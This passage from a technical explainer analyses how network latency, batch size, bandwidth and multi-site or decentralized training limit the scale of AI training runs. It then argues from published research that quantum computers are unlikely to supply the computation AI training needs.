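Each token requires three multiply-accumulates per parameter (a multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP). Training on $20N$ tokens therefore takes $60N^2$ of them. In a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to one of $E$ experts, the figure is $60N^2/E$. Putting in the largest possible $N$ gives the bound on computation:

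$$T \le \frac{1}{960\,E}\left(\frac{b}{L}\cdot\frac{t_{\text{train}}}{t_L}\right)^2 \text{ multiply-accumulates}$$

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers, a dense model ($E = 1$) and a delay of 9 microseconds. About half of that delay is the time they measured for an A100 to do even the smallest multiplication, and the rest allows for the network. Under these assumptions, the largest efficient run in three months is about $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. It would train a model of nearly 150 trillion parameters in about 730 million steps of 11 milliseconds each.

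A developer willing to leave chips idle can cut each step to a third of its length by sending the whole batch through the layers at once, with more chips working on each layer. The model can then be three times as large, and because it also needs three times as much text, training can use nine times as much computation. The absolute limit is therefore about $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP.

The limit is inversely proportional to the square of the latency, so halving the latency quadruples the limit. A tenfold reduction would raise it a hundredfold, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that is perhaps the most engineers could achieve without a very different technology. But according to Epoch AI, latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware.

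The largest possible training run also grows with the square of the time allowed, so a nine-month run could be nine times as large as a three-month one. Latency therefore limits how much computation can go into a model by a given deadline, but sets no fixed maximum. This makes it a poor argument that AGI is impossible, though it could delay AGI if reaching it takes far more than $10^{31}$ FLOP.

Fewer layers would help in the same way. Halving the number of layers and widening each one to compensate would quadruple the limit. Researchers have published little on how much capability such a model would lose. Epoch AI mentions experiments in which removing up to half of the middle layers from a trained model did only slight damage. This doesn't show that developers could train the shallower model from scratch.

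Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their result could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, because every input is uncertain and most enter the calculation twice. Epoch AI assumes slower networks, but also larger batches and up to nine months of training, and estimates the limit at between $3 \times 10^{30}$ and $10^{32}$ FLOP.

### How large a batch can be

The most important uncertainty is the batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but the benefit shrinks as the batch grows, just as asking ten more people improves a poll of ten far more than a poll of a hundred thousand. Eventually, adding more text to the batch barely improves the gradient, and developers could use that text for another step instead.

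The critical batch size is roughly where this happens. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a definition from earlier work at OpenAI. Suppose a model has to reach a given accuracy. With very small batches it needs the least text, $D_{\min}$, and with enormous batches it needs the fewest steps, $S_{\min}$. At a batch size $B$ in between, the needs are:

$$D = D_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right), \qquad S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right)$$

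At the critical batch size $B_{\text{crit}}$, training takes twice the minimum text and twice the minimum number of steps. A batch ten times larger cuts the number of steps by just under half, but it needs 11 times the minimum text and therefore 5.5 times as much computation as at the critical size.

If the critical batch size grows quickly as models get larger, developers can use more chips at once and latency becomes less of a limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows fairly slowly, in proportion to the cube root of model size, based on the idea that it depends on how accurate the model already is. When they tried a faster growth rate from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the efficient range grew from $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP. This assumption affects their results far more than any other, and they complained that researchers had paid it very little attention.

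Researchers have since studied the critical batch size more closely. Bergsma and colleagues at the chip maker Cerebras trained hundreds of small models with different batch sizes. They found that the critical size grows with about the square root of the amount of training text and doesn't depend on model size or accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had found almost the same rate in 2024 with a different set-up, which makes the result more convincing. When Epoch AI put Zhang's formula into the simulator, the point at which utilization falls moved from $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP.

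The optimal batch size gives the best model for a fixed amount of text and is usually smaller than the critical batch size. In the latest work on it, *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) fitted a formula to 246 training results and compared it with earlier formulas. His optimum also grows with the amount of text, and faster than Bergsma's. The table shows how much the batch size grows under each formula when the training text grows a hundredfold.

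| Source | Batch size | Growth with training text $D$ | Increase for 100 times the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (assumed) | critical | $D^{0.33}$ | 4.6× |
| Bergsma and colleagues | optimal | $D^{0.38}$ | 5.8× |
| Zhang and colleagues | critical | $D^{0.47}$ | 8.7× |
| Bergsma and colleagues | critical | about $D^{0.5}$ | 10× |
| Schaipp | optimal | $D^{0.57}$ | 14× |
| DeepSeek, as converted by Schaipp | optimal | $D^{0.69}$ | 24× |

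These differences add up over a large run. By the Chinchilla rule, the $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP run forecast for 2030 would train a model of about 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens. With batches of 4 million tokens, it would take 200 million steps, and each could last at most 39 milliseconds if the run were to finish in three months. Zhang's formula allows batches of about 180 million tokens, which would reduce the run to 4.5 million steps of at most 1.7 seconds each.

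The formulas may not hold that far. The largest run that Bergsma and colleagues describe used about 100 billion tokens, one eight-thousandth of the text in this example. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained half-trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters for another 2 billion tokens at various batch sizes, to find the largest batch that did no noticeable harm. This critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, then levelled off at around 17 million tokens. They say it is unclear whether this pattern fits the square-root rule.

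Even if no model could use a batch larger than 17 million tokens, the limit would be about 18 times higher, because that batch is over four times the size of the one in the latency calculation. Merrill and colleagues also found that the usual theoretical shortcut for estimating the critical batch size gave answers that were far too low. The idea behind the cube-root assumption rests on that shortcut. This later evidence suggests that the latency limit is further away than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated, though nobody has published measurements at anything like the scale where the limit would matter.

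Developers can also adapt to the critical size. Merrill and colleagues started a run with small batches and doubled the batch size as the critical size rose. Their model needed 43% fewer steps than the original and was slightly better. Bergsma and colleagues point out that a smaller model trained on more text can use larger batches, so it may be the better choice for a developer who wants to finish training quickly.

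### Faster links inside a data centre

Extra bandwidth is most valuable in the links inside a rack, because splitting each layer of a model across several chips requires so many exchanges between them. On Rubin, the direct links between neighbouring chips are 18 times as fast as the wider network. If a developer splits each layer across more chips than the direct links connect, some of this traffic has to use the slower network, and the chips sit idle until it arrives.

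In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, the largest efficient training run grows with the fourth power of network bandwidth as long as the network is the limit, so doubling the bandwidth would allow a run 16 times as large. This is why specialized links could extend the efficient range from about $10^{28}$ to $10^{30}$ FLOP. Beyond that, more bandwidth does little without lower latency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated a hypothetical network that connects any number of H100s as fast as those within one machine, with a tenth of today's latency. Training on it stayed efficient up to about $5 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP.

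Optical links could provide part of that imaginary network. At very high data rates, copper cables work only over a few metres, while glass fibre can carry data at the same rates across a building. Optical links could therefore give many more chips the bandwidth that only chips close together have now.

They would do much less for latency. Light in fibre travels at about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and signals in copper are about as fast. Crossing 100 metres of fibre takes half a microsecond, a small part of the 9 microseconds in the calculation. Most of the delay comes from the equipment at either end and from starting each computation on the chip, so replacing the cable leaves the delay almost unchanged.

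Making links ten times faster today probably wouldn't let developers train much larger models, since the largest runs with published estimates are well below $10^{28}$ FLOP. It would save developers some money and give users faster answers from models that run on several chips. By 2030 the same improvement could matter a great deal, unless developers have already solved the problem by using larger batches. Network bandwidth is a plausible future bottleneck for training, and engineers know how to increase it.

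### Connecting distant data centres

A developer who can't get enough power at one site may want to train one model at several. Splitting the training data between sites suits this best, because the sites need to exchange gradients only once per step.

For the trillion-parameter model, each exchange is 2 TB, or 16 terabits. Sending that takes 16 seconds at 1 terabit a second and 0.16 seconds at 100 terabits a second. Light in fibre also takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km, whatever the bandwidth. Epoch AI considers an 11,000 km loop connecting the major US data centres. An exchange requires two trips around the loop, which adds a delay of 110 milliseconds. At 100 terabits a second, the exchange takes 0.27 seconds in total. Ten times the bandwidth would reduce this only to 0.13 seconds, because light's travel time accounts for most of what remains.

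With a delay of 110 milliseconds per step, a training run could still complete 240 million steps in 300 days. If each batch has 60 million tokens, the largest size OpenAI is rumoured to have used for GPT-4, those steps are enough for a run of $6 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP. With batches of 4 million tokens, the limit would be only about $2.7 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, barely more than the run forecast for 2030. So the critical batch size also determines how far apart the sites can be.

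Epoch AI bases its bandwidth estimate on the Teralynx 10, a Marvell network switch that handles 51.2 terabits a second. With one such switch, exchanging the gradients of a 16-trillion-parameter model takes 5 seconds, and the largest training run possible in 300 days is $3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. But operators can install many switches and fibres side by side. Epoch AI considers 8 to 32 switches per pair of sites realistic, partly because Google has built a network on that scale. Epoch AI also expects switches to be about 7 to 17 times faster by 2030. Its final estimate is 4 to 20 petabits a second (a petabit is 1,000 terabits), which would support runs of $3 \times 10^{29}$ to $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP.

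By the same forecast, power is likely to run out before bandwidth does. Adding fibre is also cheap compared with buying the chips it connects. Training a model across several data centres is not new. Google reportedly did so with Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, though it is unclear how far apart the data centres were.

### Exchanging data less often

Sites can also avoid most of the traffic. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed that each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before it exchanges anything. When the $M$ sites do synchronize, they work out how far each copy $\theta_m$ has moved from the common starting point $\theta_{\text{start}}$ and take the average:

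$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{start}} - \theta_m\right)$$

The system treats $\Delta$ as one large gradient and uses it to update the common model. It also carries over some of the direction of earlier updates, which works much better than just averaging the copies. Every site then continues from the new common model.

The copies may drift apart between exchanges, making their average worse than a model trained in the ordinary way. In the first experiments, with eight groups of chips, Douillard and colleagues found that the average was no worse, although the groups communicated 500 times less. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) then used results from smaller models to predict that the method would often do better than ordinary training on the same text. Tests on models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters confirmed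 this, with over 100 times less communication.

The early versions made all sites wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a system that removes this requirement. It divides the model into 24 parts and synchronizes one part at each step while the chips carry on training. A central program combines the copies from whichever groups of chips are ready. In a test with chips of different speeds, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 when the program never waited for slower groups. Waiting briefly for them brought the score back to 37.0, and the chips lost no time.

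The team compared the method with ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tasks with the new method and 70.1 with ordinary training. On image tasks, it averaged 58.8 and 58.7. Results on single tests varied more. With the new method, a mixture-of-experts model scored 84.5 instead of 89.0 at describing images, but 46.9 instead of 43.4 at answering questions about infographics. The team attributes such differences to noise, which is plausible since they go both ways.

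Tolerating failures may be as valuable as saving bandwidth. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In ordinary training, one failure can stop the whole cluster while the system reorganizes itself. The team simulated such failures and estimated that the cluster would do useful work only 58% of the time, even with software that can carry on with fewer chips, compared with 88% if the chips were split into eight independent groups. The simulations used a few thousand real chips at most, so these percentages are less certain than the test scores.

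The method also works over fairly ordinary connections. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Decoupled DiLoCo has trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. At one byte per parameter, sending one copy of that model takes 19 to 48 seconds. Training would be far too slow with that delay after every step, but the delay matters little if the exchanges are rare and happen in the background.

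The evidence comes from models much smaller than the best ones. Training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. The team reports that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, but drift between copies could cause problems at scales nobody has publicly tested. If drift doesn't cause problems, the distance between data centres will hardly limit training.

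### Home broadband and 5G

Some projects go further and train models over the public internet, on computers that belong to many people. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens this way, and anyone could join or leave during the run. They say the model is competitive with models trained in data centres with similar or larger amounts of computation. For *Agora* (2026), the company Pluralis Research split a model by depth across 330 computers, so that no participant needed to hold the whole model. Most of the computers had consumer graphics cards, and the training lasted 40 days.

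These results are impressive for slow and unreliable connections. But training Covenant-72B took about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4, and larger models have more data to exchange. The table shows how long the trillion-parameter model would spend sending data over different links during its 625,000 steps, assuming each link always runs at full speed.

| Link | One exchange of 2 TB | Exchange after every step | Exchange every 100 steps |
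|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits/s (home broadband) | 44 hours | 3,200 years | 32 years |
| 1 gigabit/s (fast home fibre or very good 5G) | 4.4 hours | 320 years | 3.2 years |
| 1 terabit/s | 16 seconds | 116 days | 28 hours |
| 100 terabits/s | 0.16 seconds | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

If computers exchange updates every 100 steps, a link of 1 terabit a second is easily enough, but a home connection would still need decades to transfer the data. Compressing the updates can shorten these times, and splitting the model gives each computer less to send. Even so, a few more fibres between data centres would help in training the largest models far more than upgrading everyone's broadband.

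Faster public networks don't do much for people who use a finished model either. A model that writes 80 tokens a second produces only about 320 characters, or 2.6 kilobits, a second, which even an old mobile connection can carry. Video needs far more bandwidth, and a robot that relies on a distant data centre also needs low latency. 5G could help with these uses, but it wouldn't help Roy's rescue drone in a place with no signal.

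## Whether quantum computers could supply the missing computation

Better memory and faster networks only keep ordinary chips busier. Quantum computers would calculate differently, and some people hope they could lift the limit on arithmetic. Tim Dettmers, who thinks ordinary computers can never reach AGI, wrote in a forum comment that quantum computing was the "only real possibility that I see".

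A quantum computer would be vastly faster than an ordinary one at a few kinds of problem and slower at almost everything else. It can supply computation for AGI only if training or running an AI system involves one of those few kinds of problem.

### Qubits, interference and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition of the two, which physicists describe with a pair of numbers called amplitudes. If the amplitudes for 0 and 1 are $a$ and $b$, measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability $|a|^2$ and 1 with probability $|b|^2$. After the measurement, the qubit is either 0 or 1, and its original amplitudes are lost.

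Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. One common quantum operation works a bit like a coin toss. If the qubit starts at 0, the operation gives both outcomes an amplitude of $1/\sqrt{2}$, so a measurement would show 0 or 1 with equal probability. Tossing a real coin a second time would leave the result just as random. Doing the quantum operation a second time gives:

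$$\text{amplitude of } 0 = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} = 1, \qquad \text{amplitude of } 1 = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0$$

The two routes to 1 cancel, so a measurement always shows 0. Physicists call this interference. A quantum algorithm is a sequence of operations that makes the wrong answers cancel and the right ones reinforce each other.

A group of $n$ qubits can store at most $n$ ordinary bits, by a theorem called Holevo's bound, even though it has $2^n$ amplitudes, one for every string of $n$ zeros and ones. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) calls the number of amplitudes one of the first enticing facts a student learns about quantum computing, because it suggests an exponential advantage in storing information. Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) says that 300 qubits can in theory store more information than there are particles in the known universe.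 Writing down the amplitudes of 300 qubits would take about $10^{90}$ numbers, but measuring the qubits gives only 300 bits.

If a quantum computer put every possible answer in superposition and then measured, it would show one of them at random, so it can't try them all at once and report the best one. It is faster than an ordinary computer only where someone has found a way to make the wrong answers cancel, and researchers have done this for a fairly short list of problems.

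### Exponential and quadratic speed-ups

With an exponential speed-up, a problem that takes an ordinary computer $2^n$ steps might take a quantum computer only $n^3$. For $n = 100$, that is a million steps instead of $10^{30}$. Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers has roughly this advantage over every known ordinary method. So does simulating molecules on a quantum computer, because their electrons are quantum objects.

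Grover's algorithm gives a quadratic speed-up for searching an unsorted list. It finds one item among $N$ in about $\sqrt{N}$ steps, so searching a trillion possibilities takes about a million steps.

In *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2015) observed that some people had found the best-known uses of quantum computers inconveniently narrow. Algorithms for machine learning seemed to promise broader uses. In *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025) surveyed the quantum algorithms that developers of today's AI models could conceivably use. The table lists the main candidates, leaving out constant factors and the extra computation needed for accuracy.

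| Task | Steps on an ordinary computer | Steps on a quantum computer | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search $N$ possible training settings | $N$ | $\sqrt{N}$ | slow operations |
| Multiply two tables with $N$ rows and $N$ columns | $N^3$ | $N^2$ | slow operations, loading data |
| Group $n$ pieces of training data by similarity | $n$ | $\log n$ | loading data, data must form clear groups |
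| Solve $n$ linear equations | at least $n^2$ | $\log n$ | loading data, reading the solution |

Multiplying tables of numbers matters most because it makes up most of the work in both training and inference, but it gains the least from a quantum computer. Where an ordinary computer needs a million steps, a quantum computer would still need about 10,000 to multiply tables, compared with 1,000 for a search. Grouping data faster could also help, since developers group their training text to remove duplicates and choose the most useful parts.

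### Ten billion times slower

Quantum operations are slow, partly because qubits make so many errors. To get reliable results, engineers combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit and keep checking it for errors. Under optimistic assumptions, a future quantum computer might do one logical operation every 10 microseconds, or $10^5$ a second in sequence, while a single H100 does about $10^{15}$ operations a second.

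Suppose both machines search $N$ possibilities, and checking each one takes $s$ steps. The quantum computer catches up when:

$$\frac{\sqrt{N} \times s}{10^5} = \frac{N \times s}{10^{15}} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \sqrt{N} = 10^{10}$$

At that point each machine has run for $10^{10} \times s / 10^5 = 10^5 \times s$ seconds. If a check takes 1,000 steps ($s = 1{,}000$), that is $10^8$ seconds, or about three years, and the quantum computer is slower on any shorter search.

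Checking a candidate answer in AI takes far more than 1,000 steps. Running a model with 100 billion parameters on a single token takes $2 \times 10^{11}$ operations, which puts the break-even point at over 600 million years. Adding machines also speeds up a quantum search less than a classical one. A hundred accelerators search a hundred times as fast as one, but a hundred quantum computers search only ten times as fast as one, because each still needs $\sqrt{N/100}$ steps for its share.

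Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) made a more detailed comparison in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*. They wrote it at Microsoft, which is developing quantum computers, and they deliberately favoured the quantum side. They compared a quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits that can all work at once against one ordinary chip from 2020. Even so, the quantum computer needs 200 successive operations and almost 500 logical qubits to multiply two 16-bit numbers. The whole machine manages about 10,500 of these multiplications a second.

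Hoefler and colleagues then asked how many multiplications each check could contain if the quantum computer had to beat an ordinary one within two weeks. With a quadratic speed-up, the limit was 0.2, so even one multiplication per check is too many. With a cubic speed-up, where the ordinary computer needs $X^3$ checks for every $X$ on the quantum one, the limit was 45,800, and with a quartic speed-up it was 2.8 million. They concluded that quadratic speed-ups are not enough.

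Quantum computers compare better with ordinary chips when the steps of a check have to happen one after another, because an ordinary chip is fast only when it does many operations side by side. In the extreme case, a check could contain several thousand multiplications. But AI calculations are easy to split into operations that run side by side, which is why developers use accelerators for them.

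The break-even time falls with the square of the quantum computer's speed. If the computer does $q$ operations a second, the break-even time is $10^{15} \times s / q^2$ seconds, so a machine a thousand times faster breaks even a million times sooner. The 1,000-step search would then break even in less than two minutes. Gundlach and colleagues think quantum computers that use light might be much faster than present designs, though they have other complications. Even on a machine a thousand times faster, the search that runs a 100-billion-parameter model for every check would take over 600 years to break even against one accelerator, and developers have hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

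The gap is wider when price is included. Gundlach and colleagues found that an ordinary chip does about $10^{13}$ times as many operations per second per dollar as a quantum computer. They used the rental price of a 27-qubit IBM machine, so the ratio could fall a lot as the technology matures. Allowing for progress, they estimate that a quantum search over training settings would be worthwhile only with at least about $10^{24}$ settings to choose from. The largest search over training settings they know of tried several hundred.

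Quantum computers look no more promising for multiplying tables of numbers (matrices). If a quantum computer is ten billion times slower per operation than an ordinary one, it breaks even only when the tables have ten billion rows and ten billion columns. At $10^5$ operations a second, one such multiplication would take about 32 million years. The tables in Llama 3.1 405B are typically about 16,000 wide. In almost every scenario Gundlach and colleagues tried, quantum computers had no advantage in ordinary table multiplication before 2050.

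### Getting data in and answers out

Exponential speed-ups could overcome slow operations, and several machine-learning algorithms claim to have them. Most descend from HHL, an algorithm that Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd invented in 2008. HHL takes a system of $n$ linear equations, $Ax = b$, and prepares a quantum state whose amplitudes are the solution $x$. The time it needs grows roughly as:

$$\log(n) \times \frac{\kappa\, s}{\varepsilon}$$

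Here $s$ is the number of non-zero entries in each row of $A$, $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly small changes in the equations can affect the solution. The amplitudes of 30 qubits can hold a solution with a billion entries, whereas an ordinary computer needs a billion steps just to write it down.

Aaronson lists four conditions for this advantage. The computer must load $b$ quickly. It must also have fast access to $A$, which usually means that most of its entries are zero. $\kappa$ must stay small as the system grows. Finally, the user must need only a little information about $x$, such as its largest entries or one overall statistic, because measurement destroys the state. Finding the value of one chosen entry generally requires running the whole algorithm about $n$ times. If any condition fails, the exponential speed-up can disappear.

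Training a neural network on text does not meet at least two of these conditions, because the input is enormous and the developer needs all the parameters as output. Gundlach and colleagues discuss a proposal that uses HHL to imitate a certain kind of trained network. The resulting system answers questions as that network would, but it never produces parameters that anyone could copy to an ordinary computer.

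Hoefler and colleagues estimate how fast a quantum computer could read data. If 10,000 logical qubits each take in one bit every 10 microseconds, the computer reads 1 gigabit a second, a ten-thousandth of the rate of the ordinary chip they use for comparison. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, come to 60 TB. The quantum computer would need more than five and a half days to read them once, compared with 48 seconds for the chip.

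Taking five days to read the text once would be tolerable in a training run of several months, but a quantum computer can't keep a copy of a quantum state for later use, so it has to load the data again each time it repeats the algorithm. The parameters are a bigger problem than the text. If a quantum computer had to read a trillion one-byte parameters at every training step, each step would take over two hours, and the 625,000 steps in the earlier example would take 158 years. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quantum computers will suit "big compute" problems on small data.

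A quantum random access memory (QRAM) might solve this by holding ordinary data and letting the computer read every entry at once in superposition. *Resilience of quantum random access memory to generic noise* (2020) finds that a QRAM with $N$ entries could answer a query in about $\log N$ steps, but would need extra qubits in proportion to $N$. For 60 TB of text stored bit by bit, that is hundreds of trillions of qubits.

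Jaques and Rattew (2023), in *QRAM*, distinguish active memories, whose parts need outside control during every query, from passive ones, which would work without it. They show that an active memory removes most of the quantum advantage in linear algebra. Aaronson's explanation is that if every stored number needs its own processor, those processors could solve the equations in about $(\log n)^2$ steps without a quantum computer. Jaques and Rattew consider a passive memory that uses few resources and works at large scale unlikely with any existing proposal. They haven't proved that it's impossible, and the 2020 paper describes the question as unsettled.

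Some of the promised quantum speed-ups have vanished, even when the data is already loaded. In *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling* (2019), the computer scientist Ewin Tang explains that many quantum algorithms assume their input has already been prepared as a quantum state, although preparing it could take as long as solving the problem on an ordinary computer. To make the comparison fairer, Tang gave the ordinary computer prepared input too, in a data structure that lets it quickly pick entries at random, with larger entries more likely to be picked. Ordinary algorithms could then make recommendations, find the main patterns in data and group similar items without being exponentially slower than quantum ones.

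Aaronson had already described a simple case in 2015. A quantum algorithm for deciding which of two groups an item belongs to takes about $\log(mn)/\varepsilon$ steps, where $m$ is the number of items in each group, $n$ the number of features and $\varepsilon$ the error. Random sampling on an ordinary computer takes about $\log(mn)/\varepsilon^2$ steps. For an error of 1%, the ordinary computer needs a hundred times as many steps, but each step is about ten billion times faster than a quantum computer's.

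### A proven advantage on ordinary data

Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, found a way to load data without a quantum memory. Several of them work at Google's quantum computing laboratory. Their machine reads one piece of data at a time, makes a small change to its qubits and throws the data away.

In the simplest version, the data say "yes" or "no" for each of $N$ items. Whenever a "yes" arrives, the machine slightly rotates the amplitude for that item. (Amplitudes are complex numbers, so they have a direction as well as a size.) Once enough data have gone by, the rotations for every "yes" item add up to half a turn, which reverses the sign of its amplitude. A quantum algorithm can then use these signs to make amplitudes cancel. If the algorithm consults the data $Q$ times and allows a total error of $\varepsilon$,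 the number of samples it needs grows as:

$$M \propto \frac{N Q^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Zhao and colleagues prove that a very small quantum computer can use this method to classify items, find the main pattern in a dataset and solve linear equations. An ordinary computer that works equally well on all such data needs a memory almost as large as the problem. The proof assumes only that quantum mechanics is correct, while most claims of quantum advantage also assume that certain problems are hard for ordinary computers. In their simulations on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in single cells, the method used fewer than 60 logical qubits to match ordinary methods that needed 10,000 to a million times as much memory.

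This is a real answer to the objection that quantum computers can't have an exponential advantage on ordinary data. But the saving is in memory, and AI developers have enough memory to store their training data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with room for the whole dataset takes about as long as their quantum computer and may be faster in practice. Sixty TB of text fits on fifteen of the 4 TB flash cards described earlier. The 60 million numbers in the simulations, at four bytes each, would take up 240 MB, less than the memory of a cheap phone.

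The quantum computer also still has to read all the data. For example, if it spent 100 operations of 10 microseconds each on every one of 15 trillion samples, one after another, it would need about 475 years. Zhao and colleagues expect that much of this work could happen in parallel, but nobody has yet worked out the full running time.

The tasks are also a long way from training a language model. Classifying film reviews as positive or negative with a linear formula is a standard exercise, and the proofs require data in which most entries are zero. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with general-purpose algorithms and left comparisons with algorithms tailored to each dataset for future work. Their method would be most useful where data arrive too fast to store, as in particle colliders, or change before a small computer can learn from them.

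### When the gradient disappears

Researchers could train quantum neural networks instead of speeding up ordinary ones. A quantum neural network is a sequence of quantum operations with adjustable settings. A quantum computer runs it, an ordinary computer works out how to change the settings to reduce the error, and the two repeat this many times.

For many such networks, however, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. *Barren Plateaus in Variational Quantum Computing* (2024) compares the result to a landscape that has a valley somewhere but is so flat almost everywhere that the slope doesn't show which way to go.

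Measurements make this worse because their results are random. The average of $M$ measurements has an error of about $1/\sqrt{M}$, so detecting a slope of size $g$ takes about $1/g^2$ measurements. If the typical slope is $2^{-n/2}$ for $n$ qubits, detecting it takes about $2^n$ measurements. With 50 qubits and 100,000 measurements a second, detecting a single slope would take more than 350 years.

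Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, explain where the flatness comes from. The error of a quantum network depends on how much two mathematical objects overlap in a space whose number of dimensions quadruples with each extra qubit. Two objects with little in common hardly overlap in so large a space, whatever the network's settings, so changing the settings barely changes the error. Designers can avoid this by confining the calculation to a small part of the space, but an ordinary computer can usually work in that small part too, so the quantum network isn't needed. They found this in all the widely used designs they examined.

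They don't claim to have proved it for every design. In some cases the ordinary computer first needs measurements from a quantum one. A good starting point might also lead a network into a useful region that nobody could have identified beforehand. Simulation may also be possible in principle but take a lot of computation in practice. *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026) also warns that a network without barren plateaus isn't automatically easy to simulate, though it claims no quantum advantage for its own networks. *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) still calls the conflict a central open question.

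Huang, Broughton and colleagues at Google (2025) describe an exception in *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems*. Their quantum networks have no barren plateaus, and ordinary computers apparently can't imitate them. They demonstrated the method on a 68-qubit processor, with a network that learned to produce strings of bits in a pattern that is very hard for ordinary computers to reproduce.

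However, Huang and colleagues designed the patterns for this purpose, and nothing suggests that language or images have the same structure. An ordinary computer can also do the training efficiently. The quantum computer is needed only to produce new strings, so even this success doesn't provide extra computation for training.

Larger quantum neural networks may learn well if they can be trained. Kempkes, Gil-Fuster and colleagues (2026) found in *Cautious optimism for deep parameterized quantum circuits* that adding parameters first made a network worse on new data and then better again, as happens with ordinary neural networks. Their networks had 8 qubits and learned from at most 48 examples. The researchers assume that training works, and they say the largest networks don't necessarily beat the smallest. Gundlach and colleagues also point to tests that found no advantage for many quantum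 networks, but add that researchers can't test large ones until large quantum computers exist. Ordinary neural networks became successful through experiments long before anyone could explain why, so theory alone may be too pessimistic about quantum ones.

### The machines of late 2026

Error correction has improved quickly. In October 2026 Quantinuum (2026), which builds quantum computers from electrically charged atoms, announced that a logical qubit on its Helios machine had set a record of about five errors per million rounds of checking. According to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, the comparable figure for Google's Willow chip is 772. Helios has 98 physical qubits and Willow has 105.

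Helios's record fidelity of 99.9995% is for storing information, which is easier than calculating with it. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports that a simple operation between two logical qubits went wrong about seven times in 100,000. The best logical qubit used 37 physical qubits, and Helios has only enough for two logical qubits of that size.

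How quickly errors fall as the code grows matters more than the record. When Quantinuum went from 7 physical qubits per logical qubit to 19, and then to 37, the error rate fell about twelvefold each time. Six more such steps would bring the rate to about two in a trillion. From this trend, Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical ones with an error rate of one in a trillion. The projection depends on the twelvefold gain continuing, which the company has tested over two steps so far. Quantinuum promises Apollo, a computer that can run any quantum program with full error correction, by 2029.

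IBM (2026) has used far more logical qubits at once. In July it announced a calculation with the University of Chicago on 70 of them. The calculation used 2,415 operations between pairs of qubits and 468 T gates, which are operations that take especially large resources to correct. The logical error rate was a tenth of the physical one. The calculation took about 15 minutes and was beyond the leading methods of simulating it on ordinary computers, but its output was random samples of no practical use. In 2025, a Harvard-led team combined all the elements of an error-corrected quantum computer on 448 atoms. The team's lead author told the Harvard Gazette that many technical challenges remain before anyone can build a machine with millions of qubits.

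*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) expects broad practical uses to need between a billion and a trillion quantum operations. IBM's calculation used about 3,000. Quantinuum's projected error rate is low enough that a hundred logical qubits could reach the top of that range. But an H100 does a trillion operations in a millisecond. Machines with trapped atoms are also slow. Gundlach and colleagues cite one from IonQ that takes half a millisecond for an operation on two physical qubits. A trillion of those in a row would take 16 years, not counting time for error correction.

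These results bear on Dettmers's forecast, which depended on whether the resources needed for error correction grow exponentially. If they did, he expected quantum computers to be interesting for chemistry but useless for AI. If they grew more slowly, he expected quantum computers to overtake ordinary ones in 2035 and be vastly ahead by 2037. If quantum computers failed, he put the chance of ever reaching AGI at zero.

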